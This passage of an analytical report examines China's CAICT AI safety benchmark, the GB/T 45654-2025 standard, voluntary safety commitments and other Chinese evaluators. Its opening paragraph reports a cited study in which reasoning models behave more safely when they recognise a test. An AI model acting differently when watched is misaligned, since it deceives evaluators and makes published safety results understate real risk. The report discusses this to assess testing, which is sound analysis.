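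In a study that CAICT cites, researchers found that some reasoning models behave more safely when they recognise a test. The effect appeared in models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters, a range that includes the version of DeepSeek R1 that CAICT tested with Ant Group. If the models in CAICT's rounds could tell that they were being tested, their true failure rates may be higher than the published ones.

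The gap is wider for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the November report did not discuss at all. AI Safety in China called the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. The January report mentions AI's use in biological and chemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability is hard to calculate. MLCommons' Chinese-language demo, by contrast, includes indiscriminate weapons among its hazards.

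CAICT says Chinese and foreign testers use similar methods, but foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. The state-led benchmark project that Chen reported in July 2026 also addresses familiar concerns such as data leaks and hallucination. Chinese institutions can also assess frontier risks when they make it a priority. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broad assessment of these risks at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

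## What weight do the results carry in China's AI governance?

CAICT's test results have no confirmed legal force. Public AI services in China must undergo a security assessment and then file with the CAC, and CAICT certificates and benchmark scores have no confirmed formal role in either step. CAICT has more influence through the standards it drafts, its closeness to MIIT and the pledges it collects from companies.

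### What companies must do before launch

The filing rules apply to generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which probably covers most public chatbots. In its January 2026 report, CAICT tells companies to complete the assessment and filing before launch, and to put visible and hidden labels on what their models generate. Filing is now routine, and Guangdong province alone had 195 filed models by 16 October 2026, according to *广东已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (陈, 2026).

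A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out safety criteria for services and how to assess them. According to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), it took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports filing, testing and evaluation. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described the draft as a complement to the CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but a company preparing to file has an obvious reason to follow it.

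The main steps are:

1. Sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. Build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 safety risks, and update it at least once a month.
3. Sample the model's output and check that at least 90% of it is free of all 31 risks.
4. Test refusals with two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer.

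Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive topic.

A model could exceed the 90% threshold overall while failing every question about one risk. The question bank needs only 50 questions for a risk such as incitement to separatism, or 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model that failed all 50 and passed everything else would score 97.5%, so an assessor who looked only at the overall rate would miss the problem.

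The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups: violations of "socialist core values" (8), discrimination (9), commercial violations (5), violations of other people's rights (7), and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine (2). None of the 31 is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, loss of control or code for cyberattacks. CAICT's coding tests are therefore useful, since a model could meet the standard and still do badly on them.

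China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticises the national standards that took effect that November. It found that they include tests of whether people or systems recognise human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

CAICT is not among the 41 organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025, which include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and another MIIT institute. The standard also serves as a reference for third-party evaluators, so a company might well use CAICT's tests to prepare for its assessment. That would make the results useful in practice without giving them official status.

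CAICT doesn't claim such status in its January 2026 report either. It describes the core of China's regulatory system as algorithm filing, security assessment and special enforcement campaigns, and discusses the AI Safety Benchmark separately, under industry practice.

The compulsory part of the system is growing. The CAC drafted rules on human-like AI services, such as AI companions, and the final version took effect in July 2026, according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A later issue reported that the national standards authority had approved work on a mandatory standard for AI agent security, and that China's main economic planning agency had promised to speed up the AI Law. CAICT's role in these projects is unconfirmed. If regulators adopted one of its test methods in a mandatory standard, its results could become much more important.

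### How CAICT influences practice without legal force

Standards are the clearest route by which the results could affect AI governance. In July 2025, MIIT's technical committee for AI standards published a guide to building a system of standards for AI safety governance in industry and information technology. It sets out which kinds of standards the ministry wants and how they fit together. It is unconfirmed whether CAICT helped write the guide, but CAICT is leading work on at least one standard for AI safety governance, which covers how a company should organise its staff, processes and controls to manage AI risk throughout a system's life.

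CAICT also starts writing standards for new products early. In March 2026 it began drafting a series of standards for "Claw" assistant agents and invited organisations to help write the one on trustworthiness, according to the National Business Daily. A developer that joins can learn what testers will look for before the standard is finished and may design its product accordingly, so the standard can affect products that never receive a certificate.

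A technical document can become a national standard fairly quickly. GB/T 45654-2025 began as a February 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. SESEC reported that the committee held a session that April to encourage companies to join pilot trials. The standard came out a year later. CAICT was not a listed drafter, so the standard isn't an example of CAICT's influence, but it shows how testing by companies can feed into rules that they later have to take seriously.

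CAICT's second route is advising the government. CAICT's 2025 safety governance report had four authors, and ChinAI found that they had ties to CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. Officials who help write a report can use its findings before it is published. It is harder to tell which findings changed a policy, because the advice is mostly private.

CAICT can also spread its recommendations to companies through AIIA. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and others for their help, and offers companies a framework covering management and technology across development, deployment and use. For example, it recommends risk assessments at the start of a project and after major changes. A company could adopt these recommendations without taking part in CAICT's tests.

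### The AI Safety Commitments

CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments and published them through AIIA in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed at first, and 22 had signed by January 2026. The pledges cover risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety.

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done in these areas. They described 43 practices in all, according to an unconfirmed count. CAICT hosts the disclosures on its website, where outsiders can at least compare what the companies say about themselves.

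The same month, CAICT led the release of an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, at the World AI Conference. It has seven commitments:

| Commitment | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Appoint a safety leader and team; set risk baselines |
| Model testing | Red-team a model (attack it to find weaknesses) before each release or update |
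| Data security | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt business data and control access |
| Infrastructure | Run penetration tests; prepare a response to incidents |
| Transparency | Disclose a model's abilities, limits and possible risks |
| Frontier safety | Do research; assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings |
| International cooperation | Share methods for finding, assessing and controlling risks |

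The last commitment is new, and the sixth now includes preventing frontier risks as well as researching them. The document presents the members of CnAISDA as its initiators, but they are research institutions, and most of the commitments are about what developers do. It is unconfirmed which companies have signed the expanded version.

The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. They choose their own risk baselines, which should be "realistic". They promise to test a model before release, but they don't promise to publish the result or to cancel the release if the model fails. The international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, go further. Signatories, including Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Those commitments are also voluntary,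 but an outsider can at least ask whether a company exceeded its own thresholds.

CAICT drafts the Chinese pledges, recruits signatories through an alliance it runs, and checks on their progress. It may therefore be as reluctant to embarrass the signatories as it is when it reports test scores. The framework invites public supervision but names no independent auditor and sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

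Foreign analysts disagree about what the pledges mean. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes Chinese companies as moving closer to Western ones. China Media Project thinks the similar language hides a different, Party-led idea of safety that puts political security first. Its main evidence is that 10 of the first 17 signatories had input into the national standards.

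That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies that have to pass a content assessment would want to help write its standard regardless of what they thought about other risks. And the framework's testing commitment concerns models' reasoning and decisions, and their performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Still, the ambiguity of *anquan* gives some support to China Media Project's reading.

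### CAICT among China's other evaluators

China has no single national AI safety tester, and even CnAISDA is a network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight founding institutions, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and Peking University. It found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, and no named director. Tsinghua was the main contact point, and CAICT's vice president, Wei Liang, was due to speak at the launch in Paris.

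CnAISDA gives CAICT a route into international discussions, especially about severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called its creation a significant victory for Chinese policy experts who had long warned of catastrophic AI risks. In July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door meeting on evaluation and standards for frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Neither the meeting nor membership of CnAISDA gives CAICT authority over a model's release.

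Several other institutions test models or write the guidance that testers use. Some of them helped draft the national standard:

| Institution | Work on AI safety | Listed drafter of GB/T 45654-2025? |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | AI Safety Benchmark; Trusted AI assessment | No |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | New benchmark for large models | Yes |
| CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Yes |
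| Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security | DSPSafeBench, with the benchmark organisation SuperCLUE | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier risk assessments | Not under that name |
| Shanghai's information security testing and certification centre | Public platform for testing generative AI | No |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that CNCERT/CC organised the work on Framework 2.0 with research institutes and companies. The framework is a technical document of the national standards committee. ChinAI mentions DSPSafeBench, which includes prompts that test resistance to jailbreaks.

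The Shanghai centre launched its platform in September 2026 under the guidance of the city's cyberspace and economic authorities, according to TMTPost. The platform tests for illegal content, bias and factual errors, then suggests improvements. Its advertised accuracy in judging violations is at least 95%. If this means up to 5% of its judgements are wrong, it could misjudge 50 of 1,000 answers. The national standard allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, so a model near the limit would need a human check.

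The benchmark that attracted attention in summer 2026 belongs to the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which, like CAICT, is an MIIT institute. The centre published a call for partners on 13 July, and Chen reported that its benchmark would cover 31 risks in five categories. The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. The Securities Times confirmed the centre's leading role.

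The national standard also lists 31 risks in five groups, and the centre helped draft it. The benchmark is probably based on the standard, although neither news report links the two. If so, companies may find the benchmark more directly useful for filing than CAICT's tests, which cover subjects such as malicious code that the standard largely leaves out.

The new project also suggests that CAICT's benchmark has not become the authoritative one that CAICT wanted in 2024. The centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and called for a standardised platform to help industry comply with the rules. CAICT had similarly written in January that China lacked an authoritative, unified system of safety tests and that different institutions' results were hard to compare. A second benchmark from the same ministry could help fix this if the two institutes agree on common methods,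 but otherwise it will make the problem worse.

### How much voluntary testing achieves

Supporters of CAICT's approach can point out that it has kept its benchmark going and persuaded companies to describe their safety work within about seven months of the first pledges. Voluntary tests can also change faster than law. CAICT was testing coding models for malicious output while the national standard still concentrated on content, and regulators could later adopt the tests that work.

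Sceptics can argue that none of this has been shown to stop, delay or change a release. The sparse safety disclosures reported by China Economic Review fit this view, but they are an imperfect measure of whether companies kept their commitments. The figures go back to 2021, so they include models released years before anyone signed. The pledges also ask companies to test their models, not to publish scores, so a company could red-team every model as promised and still count as having disclosed nothing.

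Compulsory assessment also has limits. It relies partly on companies checking themselves. Under the national standard, for example, providers should organise another in-house assessment after an important model update. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. The standard also defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download may fall outside it.

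Voluntary testing could be especially valuable for such open models, but the evidence so far supports the sceptics. Two open-source coding models were already available to download when CAICT rated them high risk in July 2025. It is unconfirmed whether the developers fixed the models afterwards, or whether any regulator asked them to.
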